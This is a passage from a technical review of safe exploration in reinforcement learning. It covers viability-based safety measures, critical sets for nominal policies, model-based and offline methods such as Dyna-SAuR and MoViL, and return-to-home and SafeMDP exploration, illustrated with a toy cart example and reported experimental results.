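A pair is viable exactly when Λ_Q is above zero. In (3, 1), for instance, the cart has three viable actions. Braking leads to (3, 0), where all three actions are viable, so Λ_Q = 3. Holding leads to (2, 1), where two are viable, so Λ_Q = 2. Speeding up leads to (1, 2), where only braking is viable, so Λ_Q = 1. Λ_Q therefore ranks safe actions by how much room for error they leave.

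The learner does not know Λ, so it uses its own estimate. After each transition it records a value for the pair it tried, which is 0 if the system failed and otherwise the estimated quantity of viable actions in the new state. Only a failure gives it a value that does not depend on its estimate. Heim and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, unlimited random sampling brings the estimate for every unviable pair down to zero. The zeros spread backwards from failure, first to states where every action fails immediately and then to states that lead only to those. The learner has to start with overestimates to get the viable pairs right as well, since it might otherwise record a zero for one of them.

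Overestimating makes the agent try dangerous actions, and unlimited sampling is impossible on a real machine. The practical algorithm therefore uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value for every pair, together with its uncertainty, from the pairs tried so far. It assumes that similar pairs have similar values. For each pair it gives a normal distribution, from which one can read off the probability that Λ_Q exceeds any given level. The algorithm uses this probability in two ways:

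- The *optimistic set* contains the pairs for which Λ_Q is above zero with at least a moderate probability. The learner uses it to calculate the values it records.
- The *cautious set* contains the pairs for which Λ_Q is above a chosen safety level with a higher probability. The agent picks its actions from this set.

Suppose the predicted Λ_Q for a pair has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Λ_Q is then above 0 with a probability of 84% and above 0.1 with a probability of 69%. If the optimistic set requires a 60% probability of exceeding 0 and the cautious set requires an 80% probability of exceeding 0.1, the learner counts the pair as viable but does not try it. If samples of similar pairs reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 without changing the mean, the probability of exceeding 0.1 rises to 84%, and the learner may try the pair.

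Within the cautious set, the agent chooses the action whose value is most uncertain. If the set contains no action for the current state, the agent takes the one most likely to be safe. After a failure, it starts again from a random state that has at least one action in the cautious set.

Heim and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations, each with one state variable and one action variable. In one simulation, a spaceship hovers above a planet whose gravity grows stronger near the ground. The spaceship can change its thrust only once per second, so there are many heights from which it can no longer avoid crashing. They deliberately gave the learner a bad initial estimate, most of which lay outside the viable set. After 250 samples, the estimate had almost reached the true set, with a failure rate of 8%, or about 20 crashes.

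The other simulation was of the runner on a springy leg, with the landing angle as its action. The learner started from a small region around a known running motion. It took its smoothness settings from a model whose spring was 20% too soft, as an engineer with an imperfect model might. After 500 samples, its estimate covered nearly all of the viable set and stayed inside it. The failure rate was again 8%, about 40 failures.

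Most of the runner's failures occurred along one edge of the viable set, where the measure drops suddenly because some combinations of state and action are physically impossible. The smoothness assumption is wrong there, and the learner found the edge only by crossing it. Along the other edges, the measure shrinks gradually, and the learner found them with few or no failures.

Neither simulation compares the method with a learner that lacks the measure, so it is hard to tell how many failures the method prevented. Heim and colleagues also knew the true sets in advance, which made it easy to choose good settings for the Gaussian process. Each recorded value depends on the estimate at the time of the sample, so old records can contain errors that the learner has since corrected elsewhere. The Gaussian process version also lacks the proof that the measure will converge, which the safety guarantee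 depends on.

### Learning only the part that matters

A robot often already has a controller that works well most of the time. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe show that protecting such a *nominal policy* requires much less than the full viable set. They consider a filter that executes the allowed action nearest to the one the nominal policy π proposes. With the true viable set, this is the nearest viable action, a*(s). They then ask which other sets would produce the same actions.

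They define the *critical set* as the unviable pairs (s, a), taken in viable states, that are at least as close to the proposal as the best viable action:

|a − π(s)| ≤ |a*(s) − π(s)|.

The theorem applies to any closed set K that contains the best viable actions. A filter that uses K makes the same choices in every viable state as one that uses the true viable set if and only if K contains no critical pair.

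To prove it, suppose K contains no critical pair and the filter picks an action a from K. Since K also contains a*, a is at least as close to the proposal as a*. An unviable action that close would be critical, so a must be viable. No viable action is closer than a*, so a is one of the best viable actions. Conversely, if K contains a critical pair, its action is at least as close to the proposal as a*, so the filter may pick that action or another that is no better.

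Suppose the cart's nominal policy always holds its speed. Holding is viable in 11 of the 16 viable states, and there the filter executes it whatever else K allows. In the other five, only braking is viable, so K has to exclude both holding and speeding up. The critical set therefore contains 10 of the 15 unviable pairs in viable states. Speeding up in (2, 1) would lead to a fall, but K may wrongly allow it because the cart holds its speed there instead. For a policy that always brakes, the critical set is empty, so there is nothing to learn.

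An agent that follows its nominal policy as closely as its current estimate of the viable set allows will also explore the state-action pairs it needs to learn about. If the estimate still contains a critical pair, the filter tends to select it, and the agent learns that the pair is unsafe. Errors about other pairs remain, but they do not affect what the agent does.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe tested this on a version of the hovering spaceship. They used the learning algorithm of Heim and colleagues, except that the agent chose the allowed action nearest to that of a simple linear policy instead of the most uncertain allowed action. Over 20 episodes of at most ten steps, it collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. The final estimate covered 57% of the viable set. Even so, the filtered policy's actions differed from the best viable ones by only 2% of the action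 range on average, and by 10% at most.

In a second test, the nominal policy picked actions at random, which makes every unviable pair critical. After 197 samples, the estimate fell short of the viable set by 9%. The learner mapped much more of the set than in the first test, with about the same number of samples, because the random policy could pick any action. The linear policy's failure rate of 2% is lower than the 8% reported by Heim and colleagues, but their test used different settings and a different initial estimate, so the difference does not show that one way of exploring is safer.

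The theorem applies only while the nominal policy stays the same. As Massiani, Heim and Trimpe acknowledge, changing a policy also changes its critical set. This limits the theorem's use in reinforcement learning, where an agent that maximises return inside K can choose any pair in K. A cart that learns this way would soon discover that speeding up in (2, 1) gives a high return. The engineer still needs a control constraint to turn the task into an unconstrained problem.

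### Practising in a learned model

Gaussian processes become slow and inaccurate as the number of variables grows, so recent methods use neural networks. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Dyna-SAuR) learns a model of the dynamics and lets the agent fail in that model instead of in reality. SMBPO, described in the previous section, does this too, but Dyna-SAuR adds a filter that keeps the agent away from states where the model may be wrong.

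Several networks predict the next state, and where they disagree, the method treats the prediction as uncertain. It then trains a filter in simulation, rewarding it with 1 for every step in which the system is safe and the model certain. Entering a failed or uncertain region ends the run with a large penalty. For the filter, not knowing is therefore as bad as failing. Training repeats the following steps:

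1. Fit the model to all data collected so far, starting with an initial data set.
2. Train the filter in the model until it passes a test.
3. Train the task policy with the filter in place, and collect new data from the real system.

The new data make the model certain about a larger region, so the next filter can allow more.

In each state, the filter chooses a plane that separates allowed actions from forbidden ones. Dyna-SAuR describes the plane with a vector shorter than 1, which points towards the allowed actions and is longer the more actions the plane forbids. For a throttle between −1 and 1, the value −0.25 means that the agent may use any setting up to 0.5, and −0.75 means that it may use only settings up to −0.5. An earlier method by Lavanakul and colleagues learned the plane's coefficients directly, which is harder because many combinations describe the same plane and others describe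 planes that miss the range of possible actions. In experiments, Dyna-SAuR could not learn a reliable filter that also allowed high returns when it used those coefficients instead.

The article reports results on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs per method on each. In one, a cart must move a balanced pole to a target near the limits of its track. The other is the 17-variable walking robot, for which a grid is infeasible. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run on the cart task, and on both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures in total than any of the three methods it was compared with. Among the methods designed for safety, it had the highest return on the cart task and matched the best on the walker. A model-based method without safety measures had a higher return on both tasks.

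The number of failures excludes those during the collection of the initial data, although the comparison methods also received a warm start of the same length. On the walker, Dyna-SAuR's return soon stopped improving, and the article suggests that the method does not expand the certain region efficiently when there are many variables. Despite the low number of failures, the filter is guaranteed to protect the real system only where the model is accurate, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

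### Learning from recorded data

Wang and Zhang avoid new failures by learning from a fixed data set. Their method, MoViL, applies the state-based elimination, with its shrinking sets K₀, K₁, K₂, …, to recorded transitions. In round k, it labels a transition as positive if the transition was harmless and led to a state in the previous set. A neural network then estimates the share of the recorded behaviour in each state that gets a positive label. MoViL keeps a state if this share is at least a threshold, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1, or if the records show that k safe steps followed the state.

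They prove that the result contains no unviable states if transitions are deterministic, the network's errors are bounded, and the threshold exceeds the most the network can overestimate by. If the data also cover some safe region well enough, the result contains that region. For example, suppose the recorded behaviour stays in the region with a probability of at least 0.2 at every step, and the network is never off by more than 0.05. Both guarantees then hold for any threshold above 0.05 and up to 0.15.

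The proof fails when transitions are random. Suppose the table is slippery, the cart skids 10% of the time, and the data were collected by choosing each action equally often. In (1, 2), braking is harmless 90% of the time, so about 30% of the transitions from that state get a positive label. MoViL would keep the state, although every action there can lead to a fall.

The Dubins car experiment compared the learned set with the grid solution. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the dataset contained 200,000 transitions. FVI uses the known dynamics, and FISOR learns discounted safety values from the same data as MoViL. The table shows averages over three runs.

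| Method | Overlap with the true set | Unviable states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 minutes |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

MoViL has the largest overlap, but an engineer who can't tolerate failures might prefer FISOR, which accepted no unviable states. MoViL is designed to favour keeping states, because a state removed by mistake is never restored, and its removal can cause earlier states to be removed too.

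On 17 simulated driving and robot tasks, MoViL stayed within the cost limit every time and had the lowest average cost of seven methods. Its average cost was above zero on 12 of the tasks, so it did not achieve zero risk. One reason may be that when MoViL rejects the policy's action, it picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates without checking whether that action is viable.

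### Learning safety and the task together

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* does without a separate filter. As mentioned earlier, it caps the value of continuing the task at a safety value. If we leave out the disturbances, its equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), g(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ], Y(s, a) },

where Y is the discounted safety value of the current policy, calculated from the margin g. If an action promises a task value of 5 but has a safety value of −1, the −1 counts, and the agent looks for something better. The cap also affects safe actions. If two of them promise 5 and 3 but both have a safety value of 2, the agent cannot tell them apart by their task values. The designer therefore has to scale the margin to match the returns.

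The article proves for finite problems that, once learning has converged, the policy is safe and earns the highest return possible within the safe set. The proof does not cover the policy before convergence. In experiments with neural networks on continuous control tasks, where an opponent chose the disturbances, the article reports near-zero violations in tests after training. The method also needs a margin that measures how close the system is to failure, whereas the methods that learn from failures need only a signal of whether a failure has occurred.

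### Why no learner can certify an untried action without assumptions

In all of these methods, an agent has to try actions to find out which ones are safe, but it can't try them safely without already knowing that.

Suppose an agent has never tried action a in state s, and two systems behave identically for every pair it has tried. In the first system, a leads to a safe state, and in the second it leads to failure. The agent's data are the same in both, so any rule that uses only these data gives the same answer in both. A rule that certifies a is wrong in the second system, while one that doesn't certify it keeps the agent from ever using a safe action in the first. A better algorithm or a larger network cannot change this. To certify a safely, the agent needs an assumption that rules out the second system.

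A model directly predicts where an untried action leads, which can show whether the action is safe. A smoothness assumption allows safety to be inferred from neighbouring actions by limiting how much they can differ. For example, suppose an action is safe when its safety value is at least zero. If one action has a value of 0.5, and the value changes by at most 2 per unit of action, every action within 0.25 of it is also safe.

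A backup controller also requires a limit on how far one action can take the system. Suppose an engineer knows that braking saves the cart from any state with speed 1, and that no action raises the speed by more than 1. A cart at rest in (4, 0) can then try any action, because braking still works afterwards. If an untried action might send the cart straight over the edge, braking could not save it.

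Actions that the agent has already tried are easier to certify, at least if transitions are deterministic. If the cart brakes in (4, 0) and returns to (4, 0), it can repeat this forever, so that single state-action pair is a control constraint. With random transitions, even many successful trials are not enough. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing has a 37% chance of not failing in 1,000 trials. This is why Castellano and colleagues need a lower bound on the transition probabilities before they can say, even with high confidence, that the learner has found every unsafe pair.

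| Method | What it assumes | When its guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, reachability or control barrier function | An accurate model | During learning and afterwards |
| Barrier function of Castellano and colleagues | Finitely many pairs, and a lower bound on transition probabilities | After the learner has found every unsafe pair |
| Safety measure of Heim and colleagues | Similar pairs have similar values | After convergence, which the practical version does not guarantee |
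| Critical set of Massiani, Heim and Trimpe | A fixed nominal policy | After the estimate excludes every critical pair |
| Dyna-SAuR | Initial data, and a model that is accurate wherever its networks agree | No strict guarantee, but few failures during learning |
| MoViL of Wang and Zhang | Deterministic transitions, bounded errors and data that cover a safe region | For the learned set, once training is complete |
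| Unified Bellman operator | A known safety margin and finitely many states | After convergence |

Learning from recorded data is still circular, because someone or something had to collect the data. Wang and Zhang started many of the Dubins car's runs close to the obstacle, which is harmless in a simulation but would be dangerous on a road. Records from careful drivers would contain few collisions, but also little information about the actions those drivers avoided. An engineer who has to prevent every failure from the first step therefore needs some certified pairs before learning starts, and can then use a model or a smoothness assumption to add more.

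## What the restriction gains and costs for exploration

An agent that stays within a correct control constraint can explore safely by any rule, even by picking actions at random. Suppose the cart starts in (4, 0) and picks each of its three actions with equal probability. Without a restriction, it goes over the edge after 8.6 steps on average, so it falls about 1,160 times in 10,000 steps of exploration, and someone has to put it back each time. If it picks at random from only the viable actions, it never falls.

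The restriction also leaves fewer state-action pairs to try. An unrestricted cart that starts in (4, 0) can reach 11 states with three actions each, or 33 pairs. A restricted cart can reach ten states, which have 23 viable pairs in total. Of the ten pairs it can skip, nine send the cart over the edge immediately, and the tenth leads to (0, 2), from which it cannot avoid falling.

These savings multiply over the steps of a plan. The cart's best safe plan from (4, 0) is to speed up twice and then brake twice. A cart that picks randomly from all actions follows this plan in its first four steps in one run out of 81, on average. If it picks only from viable actions, it does so in one run out of nine, because braking is the only viable action in the last two steps. The gain is much smaller when the task is to stand two cells from the edge, because the plan for that task, which is to speed up,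 hold and then brake, stays farther from danger. Random choices produce that plan in one run out of 27 without the restriction and one out of 18 with it.

Because the viable set does not depend on the reward, the agent gets these benefits again with every new task, but how much faster it learns depends on the task. In Safety Gymnasium, the rollout-based filter sped up learning in the Circle task but made little difference in Goal. Oh and colleagues prove nothing about learning speed and leave the rate of convergence to future work. A learned barrier had little effect on learning speed in Castellano and colleagues' maze, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' risk budgets slowed learning. The evidence that a restriction prevents failures is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduces the number of samples needed to learn.

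### Sets that are too small or too large

A control constraint smaller than the viable set may exclude the best plan. For example, capping the cart's speed at 1 lowered its best return from 3.61 to 3.44. The same cap doesn't lower the best return if the cart has to stand two cells from the edge, because the best plan for that task never exceeds speed 1. In general, a smaller set leaves the best return unchanged exactly when some optimal safe policy visits only state-action pairs in that set.

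The agent cannot detect such a loss itself. The capped cart learns a plan worth 3.44, and its data contain nothing about speed 2. An engineer with a model can at least bound the loss, because removing all restrictions never lowers the best return. The cart's best unrestricted return is 5.71, so the loss from the cap is at most 2.27. The true loss is only 0.17, so this bound is loose, but it would be informative if the two returns were close. Oh and colleagues recommend training with the most permissive safety filter available.

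A set that is too large is worse than one that is too small, because a single wrong pair invalidates the guarantee. The viable set is the largest control constraint, so adding even one pair to it produces a set that is not a control constraint. Some pair in the larger set can lead to failure, or to a state for which the set contains no action.

Suppose an engineer allows the 33 viable pairs and mistakenly also allows speeding up in (2, 1). A cart that starts in (4, 0) and picks allowed actions at random reaches (2, 1) in two thirds of its runs and speeds up there in a third of those, so it falls in 22% of runs. A cart that has learned to maximise its return falls every time. The set is still safe for agents that never choose that extra pair, which is why Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) can tolerate some errors when they protect a fixed policy.

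### Safe regions with no way back

Because the restricted cart never falls, it is never put back at the start. If it explores in one long run, it rolls towards the edge and eventually stays in (0, 0) forever. It passes through (3, 1) at most once, so it can try at most one of the three actions there. If it brakes, the learner never discovers that speeding up would have been better.

This conflicts with a condition in many convergence proofs. Q-learning, for example, estimates a value for every state-action pair, and its standard proof requires the agent to try every pair infinitely often. The theorem of Oh and colleagues extends an algorithm's convergence to the filtered problem only if the agent still explores enough. Restarting the agent regularly can provide the missing visits. If the cart starts again in (4, 0) after every ten steps, it can try all 23 viable pairs it can reach as often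 as needed. The other ten viable pairs don't affect its return from (4, 0).

Without restarts, no exploration rule can solve the problem. Suppose an agent faces two one-way doors. It will earn 1 per step behind one and 2 per step behind the other, but it doesn't know which is which. Nothing behind either door can harm it, so every state-action pair is viable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the better door is worth 20 and the other 10. Any rule for choosing a door picks the worse one with probability at least one half in at least one of the two possible arrangements. The reduction is still correct and the restricted problem still has an optimal policy, but the agent can't learn that policy in a single run.

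### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most exploration methods assume the agent can get back from anywhere. Many of these methods add a bonus to the reward of actions that the agent knows little about. One of them, R-MAX, adds the highest reward available in the problem. The agent then heads for whatever it knows least about, which is efficient if every mistake can be undone but may otherwise lead it into a state it cannot leave. People learning to fly a model helicopter, by contrast, stay low enough at first that they can switch off the rotor and still land safely.

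Moldovan and Abbeel turn this idea into a definition. The agent starts in a home state s₀, and someone calls it back at a random time T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

P(the return policy reaches s₀ from s_T) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the required probability of success, not a permitted risk of failure. It accounts for both random transitions and the agent's uncertainty about its environment, which the agent represents as a probability distribution over possible environments.

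The same return policy has to work across these possible environments, so it is not enough for the agent to know that a way back exists. Suppose the way home from a valley leads either north or west, with equal probability, and a wrong turn can't be undone. The agent knows there is a way home, but any return policy it picks succeeds only half the time.

Averaging the possible environments can also be misleading. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying eventually gets up the slope. In reality, there is a 50% chance that it never will.

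Moldovan and Abbeel also object to defining safety by listing allowed states or actions. In their counterexample, a policy with an 80% chance of return and a policy that is certain to get stuck use the same state-action pair, so the pair is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. But this example permits a 20% risk, and lists generally cannot express a positive risk limit. If δ is 1 and the agent knows the transitions, it must be able to return from every state it might reach, and a list of allowed pairs can express that requirement.

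Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with average transition probabilities and deduct a correction for the agent's uncertainty. For a move with an estimated success probability of p, the correction is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 when p = 0.8 and zero when p is 0 or 1. They found the correction to be about twice as large as necessary, so their agent is more cautious than δ requires.

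At every step, the agent first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best way home, and then a CMDP to find the best exploration policy that keeps this way open. On a grid of 50 by 100 squares, planning one step took between 5 and 11 seconds, compared with under 2 seconds without the safety requirement. The solutions to the CMDP were usually random policies, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel prevented this by always taking the safest action the policy allowed.

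The method was tested on elevation data for an area of Mars measuring 2 by 1 kilometres. A simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter places it could not leave. It explored for 15,000 steps, measuring the height of the ground around it. The table shows how much this reduced the uncertainty in its map, measured as entropy.

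| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. A requirement of 100% would have prevented exploration on this terrain. The table covers only one map, but the requirement also increased the share explored in randomly generated grid worlds. Moldovan and Abbeel ran between 20 and 1,000 trials for each grid size. A rover that applied the 98% requirement to the average environment did as badly as the one with no requirement.

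Requiring that the agent be able to return can limit exploration. The cart, for example, could never leave (4, 0). If the agent can restart, as in a simulator, the engineer can drop this requirement and use the whole viable set.

### Growing a certified set from a safe start

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent accepts some risk of not getting back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* instead separates what the agent has certified as safe from what it has not, and lets it move only within the certified part. The algorithm, SafeMDP, needs four things to begin with:

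- a small set of states that the engineer knows to be safe, and within which the agent can travel from any state to any other
- deterministic transitions that the agent knows
- a measurable safety value for each state, which must stay above a threshold
- a limit on how much this value can differ between neighbouring states.

The agent does not know the safety values in advance. It models them with a Gaussian process, which gives a lower and an upper estimate for each state, and repeats these steps:

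1. Certify every state that is close enough to an already certified one, given that state's lower estimate and the limit on how fast values can change.
2. Of these, keep the states that it can reach from the previous set and from which it can return through certified states.
3. Look for states where a good measurement would certify something new, and choose the most uncertain of them.
4. Travel there by the shortest safe path and take a measurement.

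For example, suppose the threshold is 0 and the value changes by at most 1 per metre. If the value at a spot is known to lie between 3 and 8, everything within 3 metres is already certified, and a good measurement could extend this to nearly 8 metres. This spot is a better target than one with a value between 3 and 3.1, where another measurement would add almost nothing.

With a chosen high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has certified every state that measurements of a given accuracy allow it to certify. It needs more measurements when the safety values are rougher. It can certify only states that it can safely reach from the starting set and return from, so it never finds a safe plain on the far side of a cliff, and it stays out of a crater where it could stand safely but not get back out. The certified set is a control constraint,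 but it can be much smaller than the viable set.

The paper's experiment also used Martian elevation data, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the threshold was 25 degrees for safety. Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. A version that skipped step 3 and measured wherever it was most uncertain also stayed safe, but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations. A rover that moved at random eventually attempted an unsafe move. Restricting the agent to a safe set prevented failures, but how much it learned depended on how it chose its targets.

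The rover experiment did not use the theorem's full guarantee, which requires uncertainty margins so wide that the rover would have explored too cautiously. It used narrower margins, intended to keep the rover safe at each iteration but not over the whole run. The Gaussian process also needed tuning before the rover could safely explore much of the terrain.

Later work weakens some of SafeMDP's requirements. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that existing algorithms learn about the safety of all decisions to guarantee convergence. This can be wasteful. For example, a rover that only has to reach a nearby rock does not need to map the whole plain.

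*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* starts from recorded data and does not need known transitions or a region known to be safe. In the cart-pole task, these data lay far from the target, so the region where the learned model is certain had to grow a lot before the cart could reach it. The region grew less for the walking robot.

When a learned model is very uncertain, a filter that requires safety under every possible model error may reject every action. Most methods assume that a safe backup controller can then take over. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes collecting more data at that point, using an algorithm that chooses each trial based on the previous ones.

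### What an agent misses by staying inside

An agent that never leaves a certified set cannot locate the exact boundary of the viable set. In the SafeMDP experiment, some moves close to the crater were safe, but the rover had too little data to certify them. More data from the safe side help locate the boundary only where safety changes gradually, as Heim and colleagues showed with a simulated runner.

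Some methods therefore collect failures on purpose. *Safe-RL with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses demonstrations in which the agent reaches its goal and others in which it deliberately violates the constraints. The violations show where the safe set ends. The agent then explores only within the learned set, but someone has to produce the violations first, which is easier in a simulator than on a real machine.

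Failures can also help an agent learn its task. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, tested this with the model of a runner on a springy leg. The state is the height of each hop, measured as the share of the runner's energy that is potential energy at the top of the hop. The action is again the landing angle, here between 0 and 30 degrees. The viable states are heights from 0.675 to 1. From a lower height, the runner falls, either immediately or after a few more hops, each lower than the last.

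The runner receives a fixed reward for each completed hop. Its policy sets the landing angle with a straight-line formula,

angle = θ₀ × height + θ₁ + random noise,

and the learning algorithm adjusts θ₀ and θ₁ in the direction that increases the reward. If the initial formula is poor, the runner may fall on its first landing from every viable height, with or without the noise. The reward is then always zero, so the algorithm has no direction to follow.

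The same poor formula may work for a hop or two from a height that is too low to be viable. Some noisy landings earn more reward than others, and the algorithm can use the difference to adjust θ₀ and θ₁. Because the formula applies to all heights, these adjustments also change the runner's behavior in viable states, and may bring the formula close enough to a good policy for the algorithm to start learning there.

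Heim and Spröwitz measured how often this would help by running 100 simulations at each point on a grid of θ₀ and θ₁ values. They compared starting only from viable heights with starting from any physically possible height. The region of values with a usable direction of improvement grew by 79% when they included the unviable starts, but by only 13% when they nearly doubled the noise, from 8 to 15 degrees.

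They then trained the runner from 50 random initial policies, once with viable starts and once with unviable starts. A trial succeeded if the policy averaged at least 15 hops. In the trials with unviable starts, the runner switched to viable starts once it averaged more than three hops, because the aim was still to run well from viable states. These trials succeeded 60% more often. The comparison may understate the advantage of unviable starts, because Heim and Spröwitz had discarded initial policies that averaged less than half a hop from viable heights, and those policies would have had little chance of improving with viable starts.

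The result applies to learners that do not know the viable set. If an engineer could mask the runner's unviable actions, the runner would never fall from a viable height, and any policy would collect the full reward for hopping. The advantage also depends on what happens between the first mistake and the fall. The runner can stumble on for several hops, and for longer if it lands better. The cart would learn very little from its four unviable states, because in three of them every action sends it over the edge immediately.

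Each of these falls may damage a real robot. Heim and Spröwitz suggest learning in simulation first, starting from more dangerous states than the robot would face in reality. They also recommend building robots that survive falls and have useful actions available while falling.

*Robot Crash Course* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning controller, tested in simulation and on hardware, that softens the impact when a legged robot falls and determines its final pose. The paper suggests that robots could then fall on purpose, for instance to cross difficult terrain. An engineer could limit the failure set for such a robot to damaging falls. States from which the robot can't avoid falling but can avoid damage could then become viable, as long as it can get up again or lie safely where it landed, and the agent would have more room to explore.
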